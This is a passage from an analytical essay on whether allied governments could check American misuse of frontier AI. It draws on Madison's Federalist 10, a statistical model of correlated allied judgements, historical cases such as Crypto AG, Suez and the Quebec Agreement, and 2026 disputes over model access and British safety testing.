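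### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. Many intelligence agencies would like to have such a discovery for themselves. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", but they mentioned no allied government in the statement. Although they saw no immediate threat to the public, they restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

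Five months earlier, Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* had openly described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Because the new weaknesses did, they are more dangerous to publish and more valuable to keep secret.

At least one ally knew about the discovery. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He said questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

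There is no comparable public evidence for other allies. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote only that AI research "could affect" some types of cryptography, in *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026). Claessens reported in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (2026) that the European Commission shared the American concerns and that German authorities might have to shorten their deadlines for replacing old encryption. Officials could have reached both positions by reading the public American warning.

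Nobody has shown that any government misused the weaknesses. Britain had some of the knowledge needed to check misuse, but it received that knowledge as a classified secret and left it to the NSA to explain the secrecy. An ally in this position could confirm that a problem existed but would find it much harder to tell the public, or a third country, exactly what the problem was.

Allied signals agencies break codes as well as protect them, so they could share an interest in keeping quiet about ciphers they can break. The NSA does both jobs, and the British and Canadian cyber centres belong to their countries' signals intelligence agencies. An agency that can break a cipher can read the messages of those who still trust it, and partners who pool intelligence all benefit.

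Allied governments have done something similar before. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. The two agencies sold rigged machines to governments around the world and read their messages. Greg Miller of *The Washington Post* reported in 2020 that the company had sold to more than 120 countries, and that several friendly governments knew of the operation or received intelligence from it. German officials were uneasy that the Americans wanted to spy on NATO members such as Italy and Spain, but had far fewer qualms about spying on countries outside the alliance. The BND left in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, and the CIA continued the operation for about another 25 years.

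The same agencies also have good reasons to want the flaws fixed. Their own ministries, banks and hospitals may use the weak cryptography, and a rival with a strong AI model could find the same flaws. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, according to YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026). One government's secret hacking tools can also leak and seriously harm its allies. In 2017, the WannaCry attack used a leaked NSA tool and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

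American, British and Australian agencies urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards designed to resist quantum computers (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Anthropic and OpenAI said these standards do not share the weaknesses. The agencies publicly called for a fix, which is evidence against the view that allied agencies will always keep a dangerous capability to themselves.

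But an agency can advise everyone to upgrade their encryption and still keep the attack secret for a while. New encryption doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded, so an agency that knows the attack may still be able to read old traffic. Secrecy also has an innocent purpose, since publishing the method now would help criminals attack systems that nobody has fixed. Either motive would lead the agencies to behave the same way today. If they still refused to share details with other countries after their own systems were safe, the innocent motive would be a less likely explanation.

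That could happen fairly soon. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, and Canada's is 2031. Countries with older equipment and less money will probably take longer, and each year of delay would make the secret more useful to the agencies that hold it.

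## How much do the interests and institutions of allied governments differ?

Allied intelligence agencies do similar work and rely on one another, which helps explain why they keep one another's secrets. But the governments above them answer to different voters and have different commercial interests. According to an old argument, these differences make oppression harder to organise.

### Madison's larger union

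In *The Federalist 10*, published in November 1787, Madison asked how a republic could stop a majority from oppressing everyone else. A minority with bad intentions worried him less, because the rest could outvote it. He thought a republic could restrain a majority either by preventing most people from having the same oppressive motive at the same time or by making it hard for those who had it to act together. He did not trust morality or religion to restrain them, because he thought both weaken as a group grows.

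Madison argued that a large republic makes a majority less likely to share an unjust aim and less able to act on one. "Extend the sphere, and you take in a greater variety of parties and interests," he wrote. Creditors and debtors want different laws, as do landowners and manufacturers, so few unjust projects will appeal to most of a large population. People who do share a bad motive will have trouble finding one another, and they will trust one another less as the number who must agree goes up. A dangerous leader who inflamed one state would struggle to inflame the others.

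Madison's argument applies only in part to an AI bloc, because a bloc picks its members, whereas his union took in thirteen existing states. The nine founders in MacAskill's Forethought proposal are the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill chose the Five Eyes because they already have arrangements for sharing secrets, and governments that trust one another with secrets tend to be alike. The other four were included because chipmaking depends on them, and they bring in some interests that Washington does not share. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines and has sold a lot of equipment to China, so the Dutch government has a commercial reason to dislike export bans.

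Allied officials can also communicate easily, whereas Madison counted on communication being difficult. But the biggest mismatch is that Madison's remedy protects people who belong to the union and can vote in it, not outsiders. The size of the new American republic did little for the enslaved people who lived there without a vote, and a larger AI bloc would not by itself do more for a country outside it.

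### Would a coalition resist authoritarian leaders?

MacAskill expected a coalition to resist authoritarianism because he thought that its members would fear one another and that few democratic leaders want to be autocrats.

Unlike Madison's argument, the argument from fear works even if the allied governments are very similar. Two governments with identical values can still each worry that the other will end up in charge, and so insist on checks.

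But a government can also accept bad terms out of fear. MacAskill writes that countries left out of an American project could, at worst, face "total disempowerment", and a government that believes this may join with whatever checks it is offered. Britain was in a similar position in 1943, when it badly wanted to be part of the atomic bomb project. In the Quebec Agreement, it let the American president set the terms on which it would share in any postwar commercial benefits. MacAskill also expects the United States to find the AI project acceptable partly because it would still control most of what happens. And the checks that members demand for themselves may not protect anyone else.

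The argument about leaders is statistical. If one in ten leaders of democracies would take authoritarian power if they could, a country that holds the AI alone has a 10% chance of having such a leader. In a group of nine countries, the median leader has these ambitions only if at least five of the nine do. The chance of that is about 0.1%, assuming each leader's ambitions are independent of the others'.

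This result depends mostly on the leaders' motives being independent. If there is a 50% chance that all nine leaders follow one shared motive (ρ = 0.5 in the model used earlier), the figure rises to about 5%. That is still half the risk of a single country, but a much smaller improvement than independence would give. Authoritarian turns do seem to cluster in time. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, including the United States and Britain, compared with 12 in 2005. The report comes from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which collects expert ratings of democracy around the world.

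One in ten may not be too pessimistic, either. South Korea is one of MacAskill's nine founders, and in December 2024 its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. The National Assembly voted it down within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. South Korea's own institutions stopped him without needing an ally to intervene. Still, the episode fits MacAskill's argument fairly well, since none of the other eight governments was attempting anything similar that month.

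The median leader's character matters only if that leader casts the deciding vote. MacAskill would give the United States 52% of the votes on most questions, so it would decide them whatever the other eight leaders are like. The others' consent would matter only on major decisions.

I think the more serious gap in MacAskill's argument about leaders is that it gives some reassurance about a coup but very little about spying on foreigners. A leader can misuse AI against foreigners without wanting a dictatorship. The elected politicians who ran the rendition and surveillance programmes after 2001 had no plans to abolish elections.

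### Counting the independent members

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much correlation reduces the information that extra opinions add. Interviewing nine people from one household gives a pollster less information than interviewing nine people from nine different towns.

Suppose each government judges a proposed use of AI with some error, and the errors all have variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of *n* judgements has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is:

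σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*

A group of *m* independent governments would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent members:

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Correlation (ρ) | Two members | Five members | Nine members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

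Nine allies with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8 independent governments. Adding more such allies can't raise the count above two, because the upper limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

A less similar ally can raise the effective number much more than a similar one. If a tenth ally joins the nine and is as similar to them as they are to one another, the effective number rises from 1.80 to 1.82. If the tenth ally is unrelated to the others, it rises to 2.17, an increase about twenty times as large.

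The difference is larger still if every member can veto a misuse. If each government has a 20% chance of backing it and ρ is 0.5, nine allies would all back it about 10% of the time. Adding a tenth close ally barely changes that figure, but adding an unrelated government instead lowers it to 2%.

The unrelated member would also veto more of the useful applications than a close ally would. If each government would approve a given application with probability 0.8, the nine allies would all agree 47% of the time. Adding a close ally lowers this to 45%, while adding an unrelated state lowers it to 37%. A government with different interests may also have its own reasons to pass secrets to a rival or leave the group with what it has learned. The others may respond by telling it less, which would make it a weaker check on them.

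These costs vary a lot among the countries that might add variety. Capital Economics judges in *The Shape of the Fractured World in 2026* that India moved from a pro-American position to an unaligned one over the previous year. India would bring different interests, but it scores only 0.26 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with the rule of law and limits on the executive. Brazil, which belongs to the BRICS group alongside China and Russia, scores 0.70, about the same as Britain. A bloc could therefore add a member with a quite different foreign policy without accepting weaker courts or a less free press.

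### How alike are the allies now?

Votes in the UN General Assembly are the usual measure of how similar governments' foreign policies are. The Jewish Virtual Library, an online encyclopedia, reproduces the State Department's figures for how often other countries vote with the United States. In 2024, 95 of 342 draft resolutions went to a vote. Britain voted with the United States on 64 of them and against it on 13. The rest, which mostly involve abstentions, count as half agreement, so Britain's overall rate of agreement was 77%.

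The table compares the nine founders in MacAskill's proposal. The UN figures come from a list of the UN's Western group, to which Japan and South Korea do not belong.

| Country | Agreement with the US at the UN, 2024 | Liberal Democracy Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 72% | 0.79 |
| New Zealand | 62% | 0.79 |
| Germany | 72% | 0.78 |
| Netherlands | 71% | 0.77 |
| Canada | 74% | 0.74 |
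| South Korea | – | 0.74 |
| Japan | – | 0.73 |
| Britain | 77% | 0.69 |
| United States | – | 0.57 |

To convert agreement into a correlation, we have to assume how often unrelated countries would agree by chance. If each were equally likely to vote yes or no, they would agree half the time, and the average agreement of 71% for the six countries with figures would imply a ρ of about 0.43. If each voted yes 80% of the time, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and ρ would be only about 0.1. So 0.5 is a defensible guess for ρ in 2024, but it may well be too high.

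Capital Economics found that agreement between the United States and its allies at the UN fell from a record high under President Biden to a record low in 2025. In February of that year, the United States joined Russia in voting against a Ukrainian resolution that its European allies supported, then abstained on its own competing text, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

Focaldata's *Mapping the New Geopolitical Axis* (2026) interpreted the voting data as a shift in the world's centre of gravity from the United States towards China, and Semafor reported this in *Global powers pivot toward China, report shows* (2026). A political scientist who maintains a database of UN votes disagreed in Good Authority's *The world isn’t moving away from the U.S* (2026). When two countries agree less often, either one may have moved, so a better test is how each votes on resolutions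 that come up every year. On these, the United States switched its vote 12 times in 2025, more than in any earlier year, while its main allies were among 104 countries that did not switch once. Focaldata's own polling also counts against a turn to China, since only 4% of British and 7% of French respondents preferred China as a partner over the European Union or the United States.

Agreement in the earlier State Department figures also depended on who governed in Washington. It averaged 51% among the Western group in 2020, the last full year of Donald Trump's first term, and 64% in 2021. The split under his second term has continued. In November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Tries but Fails to Dilute UN Human Rights Resolutions* (2026) described a concerted American effort to weaken texts on the rights of women and girls, sexual orientation and gender identity, and the International Criminal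 Court.

The effective number understates how well the allies could check the United States. The other eight may be very alike, but a check requires only that one of them differ from Washington and be able to refuse its consent. If all eight acted as one government independent of the United States, and each of the two had the same 20% chance of backing a misuse, the chance that both would back it would be 4%, compared with 20% for the United States alone.

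UN votes record what governments say in public, though, where disagreement usually has the fewest consequences. A government can vote against Washington on nuclear disarmament and still share intelligence with it. Capital Economics saw no sign that the core American alliances were breaking up, even after the tariffs and the American seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Still, Cordell found that countries with similar voting records on human rights at the UN were more likely to help with rendition, so the votes are related to at least some cooperation.

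The democracy scores also set the United States apart. Its score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, about three times the next-largest fall in any country, according to V-Dem's steering committee. The biggest declines were in limits on the executive, civil liberties, and freedom of expression and the media, while elections were largely unaffected. The scores are based on expert judgements, typically from five or more people per question, and V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the American score. Even the top of that range is below the best estimate for each of the other eight countries, whose scores are too close together to rank reliably.

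If the experts are right, the allies' institutions matter more than they did in 2024. A president who alone holds frontier AI is more dangerous when Congress resists less, and allied courts and parliaments could provide some of the missing resistance.

### Moving together on AI

On AI itself, the allies looked much more alike in 2025. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that the G7's statement on AI that June did not contain the word "safety", two years after the group began work on a code of conduct full of safety commitments. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit in February, and both then removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI, and NATO adopted a plan to bring in new technologies within 24 months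 of identifying a need.

Kraus gives much of the credit to the Trump administration, which treated foreign technology rules as attacks on American companies and threatened tariffs over some of them. But France had changed course well before Trump won the 2024 election. It first proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. Then the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that the act could kill the company. In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing strict rules for general-purpose models.

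Both American pressure and a shared fear of missing out on a valuable technology can raise ρ. Allies that give in to pressure may change their minds again when it stops. Shared fear can move governments the same way without anybody pressing them, and adding another ally with its own AI industry would do little to prevent that. Talking less about safety is far from joint misuse, but it does show that several governments can drop the same concern within about two years.

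By autumn 2026, the British and American governments again disagreed about how to regulate AI. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises reports on the dispute in *The Telegraph* and *The Guardian*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was about to give a speech saying that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves and announcing tighter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. Trump preferred self-regulation and had just presided over the signing of a voluntary accord with American developers.

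Britain stood with Washington in Paris but was arguing against it 20 months later, under a different prime minister. This supports the view that elections at different times keep allies from staying aligned for long. It is weaker evidence about misuse, because the disagreement was over how to regulate companies. In the same weeks, Britain was also lobbying the White House to restore its institute's access to unreleased American models, which gave it a reason to be selective about other disputes with Washington.

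### Courts and newspapers

Even when an allied government agrees with the host state, judges, prosecutors and journalists in that country may disagree. They have their own reasons to act, much like the judges in Madison's account of the separation of powers, and a minister who wants to please Washington often cannot stop them.

In February 2003, a CIA team kidnapped Hassan Mustafa Osama Nasr, an Egyptian cleric known as Abu Omar, from a street in Milan. He ended up in an Egyptian prison and said his jailers there tortured him. Milan prosecutors traced the team through its mobile phones and hotel bills. In 2009, a court convicted 22 CIA operatives and an American air force officer in their absence, along with two employees of Italian military intelligence. Appeal courts later convicted three more Americans.

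The convictions put the operation on the public record and made travel risky for those convicted. Portugal arrested one of them, Sabrina de Sousa, in 2015. But no American went to prison in Italy. Italian governments of both left and right claimed state secrecy and for years declined to forward the prosecutors' extradition requests. In 2014, Italy's highest appeal court threw out the conviction of the former head of military intelligence because of those secrecy claims. Italian presidents pardoned several Americans or reduced their sentences. The judiciary was independent enough to convict the people responsible, but it needed the government's help to punish them.

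The EU's Court of Justice had a more lasting effect on American policy because it could threaten business. After Snowden's leaks in 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending his data to a country where the NSA could search it. In 2015, the court struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement that thousands of companies used to move personal data to the United States, and in 2020 it struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield. In 2023, Ireland's data regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for continuing to transfer data without adequate protection.

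The second Schrems ruling led President Biden to sign an executive order in 2022 that limited American signals intelligence to what was "necessary" and "proportionate" and gave Europeans a new body to hear their complaints. A court that no American government controls had won foreigners a real concession, but it had no power over the NSA itself. Congress renewed the main law behind the surveillance in 2018 and 2024, and a president can withdraw an executive order at any time. A similar ruling on AI might stop European companies from sending data to an American model, which would be expensive for the developer, but it would not stop an American agency from using the model on data it already had.

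Newspapers can use differences between allies' laws. In July 2013, after the British government had threatened legal action, staff of *The Guardian* destroyed computers holding Snowden's files at its London office while two technicians from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, watched. The editor, Alan Rusbridger, had told officials that other copies existed abroad, and the reporting continued from New York, where the American constitution makes it very hard for a government to block publication in advance. In August, the paper announced that it was working with *The New York Times*. In September, the two papers and the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that the NSA and GCHQ had been defeating widely used encryption. Intelligence officials had asked them not to publish the story, but the editors ran it with some details withheld.

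Destroying the files in London therefore did not let British officials keep the secret, because there was a second copy in New York. That copy was useful because the allies' laws differed, and it would have been much less useful if both countries had allowed the same injunctions.

The Snowden leaks informed the public more than they limited the agencies. In 2015, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, but this gave foreigners no new protection. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 required judges to approve many warrants, but it kept most of GCHQ's powers and gave them a clearer legal basis.

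An AI bloc would give allied courts and reporters more evidence to investigate if it placed data centres, contracts and staff in their countries. A model that runs only on American servers leaves no local records, such as hotel bills, for an Italian prosecutor to follow. But AI could make leaks rarer. Snowden had access to secrets because the NSA needed many people, including contractors like him, to run its systems. If AI agents did most of that work, far fewer people in any country would know enough to tell a newspaper.

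## Can an ally act against the state that controls the models?

Courts and newspapers in an allied country can expose a misuse of AI, but they cannot switch off an American model. An allied government can withdraw its help or threaten to hold back something the United States needs, but it may then lose its own access to the models.

### The price of objecting

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks such as banking and the internet run through a few central hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the "panopticon effect", or cut others off from it, the "chokepoint effect". The United States could do both with a frontier model that runs in American data centres.

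Chokepoints work against allies as well as enemies. In 2018, the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran and threatened sanctions on companies that kept dealing with Iranian banks. The European Union wanted to save the deal and forbade European companies to comply with the sanctions. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, suspended the Iranian banks anyway. Britain, France and Germany then set up INSTEX, their own channel for trade with Iran, which completed one transaction and closed in 2023.

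A rough calculation shows when a dependent ally would speak up. Suppose an objection has a chance *q* of stopping a misuse, and stopping it is worth *B* to the ally. The objection also has a chance *r* of getting the ally cut off, which would cost it *C*. The ally gains from objecting only if *qB* is greater than *rC*, or:

*B*/*C* > *r*/*q*

If a lone objection has a 5% chance of working and a 20% chance of getting the ally cut off, objecting is worthwhile only if the ally cares at least four times as much about the misuse as about its own access. Suppose five allies object together, which raises the chance of success to 40% and lowers the chance of a cut-off to 10% because the host state is reluctant to punish all of them. Each ally then needs to care only a quarter as much about the misuse as about its access. These numbers are made up, but they show why allies would do much better to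 object jointly. Each ally would still be tempted to stay quiet and let the other four take the risk.

### The cut-off of June 2026

The American order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, gave allies some idea of what *C* might be. Ten days earlier, the White House had published an executive order asking developers to let the US government preview their most capable models before any "trusted partner" saw them. The preview was voluntary, but the threshold for inclusion was classified, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

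Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had his government lobby the White House over the following weekend for an exemption from the ban. A source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials had indicated they were more likely to lift the ban for everyone.

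The allies tried again at the G7 summit in Évian, where several delegates raised the "trusted partners" scheme over the opening dinner with American representatives, mainly Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had signed the order. Rose and colleagues reported that the partners could have been countries or companies, so the scheme might have admitted a French bank without giving the French government anything. RUSI concluded that nothing definite came of the summit. The most concrete news was that the White House and Anthropic were working, without the allies, on a way to judge how serious a flaw in a model is.

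The United States lifted the controls for all countries at once on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had given Fable 5 a classifier, a program that screens users' requests. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, in over 99% of cases the classifier blocked the technique that had worried officials.

The public evidence points more to the technical fix and American complaints than to allied pressure, though that pressure may have helped. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so the order had cut off Americans too. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, at firms including Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter against the curbs. Export lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department could treat remote use of a model as an export.

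This is not very reassuring for allies. If developers learn to sort users by nationality, the next order could cut off foreigners but not Americans, and far fewer people in Washington would have a reason to complain.

A longer ban would probably do more harm than this episode suggests. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days when the order came, and the ban lasted 18 days. According to The Next Web, British hospitals and financial firms were already using the model, but they can hardly have reorganised their work around it. A hospital that had used a model for three years and let go of the staff who used to do the same work would be in much more trouble.

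Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. In July, the European Commission was still asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, though it could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. A second supplier offers some protection against a dispute between Washington and one company, but much less against Washington itself, since both companies are American. Also in July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged it unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, or on what terms.

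### The dispute over British testing

Britain's next dispute with Washington was over access to information. The British AI Security Institute had tested most frontier models before release, but only because the developers agreed. Kanishka Narayan, the country's AI minister, told Sandle in an August 2026 interview that the government would consider regulation if the voluntary approach stopped working.

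It stopped working within weeks. According to Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic left the institute out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 in early September, the first time it had done so with any model. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them.

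*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that this was the policy "because they're American companies". Trump also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). If the government only wanted to secure American systems first, Britain would face a delay, but an objection to foreign testers would keep Britain out for good.

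On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the decision. The newspaper credited lobbying by Narayan, according to Butcher and Kommersant. This is the best public example of an ally changing American policy on access to AI, but it rests on a single newspaper's account. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) noted that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters.

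Other causes are plausible. American testers may have finished with the models. The administration was also becoming stricter with developers in general, and its AI task force had said on 9 October that they must report security incidents. There is no public account of what Narayan offered or threatened. Britain could have made testing a legal condition of selling AI in the country, but nobody has reported that he raised this in Washington.

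Results the institute published on 1 December show that it had regained access to at least one developer's unreleased models. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published the model's system card, its official safety documentation, on 17 November. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the testers had a less restricted model than the public got.

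The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of about $168. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), all three models tested came from OpenAI, and the institute planned to test other developers' models later. The results therefore do not settle whether Anthropic and Google have resumed sharing unreleased models, or whether American officials tested GPT-6.2 Astra first.

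The institute's skill gives Britain modest leverage. It spent five months building Zero Energy, and its results supported OpenAI's decision to give the model its highest cyber risk rating. An American government that shut the institute out would lose a capable second opinion. But the United States has its own testing centre and will need Britain's less as that centre improves.

### How often do allies restrain a stronger partner?

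Political scientists have studied the related question of how far allies influence one another's decisions about war for decades. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015), Michael Beckley tested the common worry that allies drag the United States into wars. He searched US militarised disputes from 1948 to 2010 for cases where the country fought because of an alliance and not its own interests.

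Beckley found only five possible cases: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these, American leaders had other reasons to act. He explained that a superpower with many allies has a lot of freedom because it can use loopholes in its treaties, limit its help, and play one ally's wishes off against another's.

Beckley studied whether allies can pull the United States into a fight, but the freedom he describes should also help it resist allies who try to hold it back. If one ally refuses to help with an AI operation, the United States can often ask another, as it could with rendition.

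Songying Fang, Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds studied restraint directly in *To Concede or to Resist?* (2014). They modeled a crisis as a game in which one state makes a demand of another, and the target has an ally. The ally advises the target to concede or resist, and the target risks damaging the alliance if it ignores the advice. In the model, the ally can talk the target into a settlement when the target values the alliance highly and has few alternatives to it. Their statistical analysis of past crises supported this prediction.

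By this logic, the less dependent state can usually restrain the more dependent one, but not the reverse. In 1956, Britain and France invaded Egypt with Israel to take back the Suez Canal. The pound came under pressure, and the United States blocked Britain's access to emergency money from the International Monetary Fund until Britain agreed to withdraw. Britain had no comparable hold over the United States. In an AI bloc, the United States could threaten to cut off any ally's access to the models, while an ally would need to control something the United States could not easily replace to apply similar pressure.

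Weaker allies do sometimes restrain a stronger state, particularly when they have help inside it. In April 1954, the Eisenhower administration considered air strikes to save a French garrison under siege at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. Leaders in Congress said they would support the strikes only if allies took part, above all Britain. Churchill's government refused, and the strikes never happened. Eisenhower had doubts of his own, so Britain's refusal was not the only reason, but it mattered because Congress had made allied support a condition. Congress could give allies similar influence over AI by requiring their consent for certain uses, but not if it defers to the president.

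### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

The consent clause in the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill signed in August 1943, gave Britain a veto over American use of the atomic bomb. The United States did ask for Britain's consent to using the bomb against Japan. Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson gave it on 4 July 1945, 12 days before the first test explosion, at a meeting of the committee that oversaw the joint work. Churchill later wrote that whether to use the bomb had never been an issue. The clause therefore made the United States consult its ally, but it never restrained American action, because the two governments wanted the same thing.

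Britain lost its veto over American nuclear weapons soon after the war. Roosevelt and Churchill had kept the agreement that granted it secret, and most members of Congress did not know about it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which banned sharing nuclear secrets with any country. When leading senators learned of the veto in 1947, they were appalled and wanted it removed. Britain needed American economic aid and wanted technical information for its own bomb, so in January 1948 it gave up the veto in return for a limited exchange of information. It also let the United States have the Belgian Congo's uranium for the next two years.

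The loss mattered in November 1950, when Truman told reporters during the Korean War that using the atomic bomb was under active consideration. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington and asked Truman to promise to consult Britain. Truman did so in private, but his advisers kept the promise out of the public statement, which said only that the president wished to keep the prime minister informed.

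Britain's veto was easy to lose because it depended on a secret promise between two leaders, which did not bind their successors or the legislature. Britain also had no physical control over the weapons, so the United States could have used them whatever Britain said. MacAskill's plan to split encrypted model weights among the founding members is meant to address this lack of physical control.

Britain recovered some influence, though not its veto, by building its own weapons. It tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share nuclear secrets again. By then Britain had much more to offer, and a US refusal would have hurt it much less.

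### Refusing to help

An ally without a veto can still withhold its cooperation. In September 2025, the United States began bombing boats in the Caribbean that it accused of carrying drugs. Britain, which has several territories in the region, had been helping the Americans find smugglers so that the coast guard could stop and search their boats. In November, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats more than a month earlier because it believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit in them.

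The strikes had killed 76 people by the time of CNN's report and more than 100 by the end of the year, and they continued into 2026. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, disputed the story and said nothing had impeded the operation. Britain has not publicly confirmed the suspension. If the report is right, Britain knew what was happening, objected to it, and bore whatever retaliation followed, but could not act effectively because the Americans had their own aircraft and satellites.

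Still, the case is mildly encouraging, because there is no public sign that the United States punished Britain, even though Britain depends heavily on American intelligence. Quietly withholding help may expose an ally to much less retaliation than trying to block an operation.

In 2003, Turkey controlled something harder to replace, a land route into northern Iraq. The United States wanted to send tens of thousands of troops through Turkey to invade Iraq, and it offered billions of dollars in aid. On 1 March, the Turkish parliament narrowly failed to approve the plan. The United States sent the troops to Kuwait instead and invaded from the south less than three weeks later. Turkey's refusal changed how the United States fought the war but did not prevent it.

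The equivalent for AI would be an ally that hosts a data centre the United States needs. If an operation can run just as well in Virginia, the ally can refuse to take part but can do little to stop it. Refusing has more effect when the ally supplies something essential, such as data from a cable that lands only on its territory.

### What the allies could hold back

The allies' strongest leverage is in the chip supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on advanced chips. Japanese companies supply most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that the machines expose. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. If these three countries stopped supplying the makers of American AI chips, production would eventually fall sharply.

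Supply-chain pressure would take a while to work, though. An American developer can cut off an ally's access within hours, whereas a ban on new lithography machines leaves every existing machine and chip in place. Factories would run into trouble sooner if ASML also withheld spare parts and engineers, or if the chemicals ran out, but the United States could still use the chips it already had. Supply-chain leverage is therefore better suited to a long dispute over the terms of access than to stopping an operation that will end within a week.

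The United States also has leverage over the same companies. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources that the company makes in San Diego, and American export rules reach many foreign products that contain American technology. So far, Washington has mostly used the allies' position for its own ends. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan both adopted wider controls on chipmaking equipment.

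Leverage of this kind can also weaken with use. In July 2019, during a dispute over forced labour in the Second World War, Japan tightened its exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. South Korean factories avoided major stoppages by using their stocks and finding other suppliers, while the government paid for domestic production. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. An ally that cut off the United States would give it a strong reason to build replacements, and the United States has more money to do so than South Korea had.

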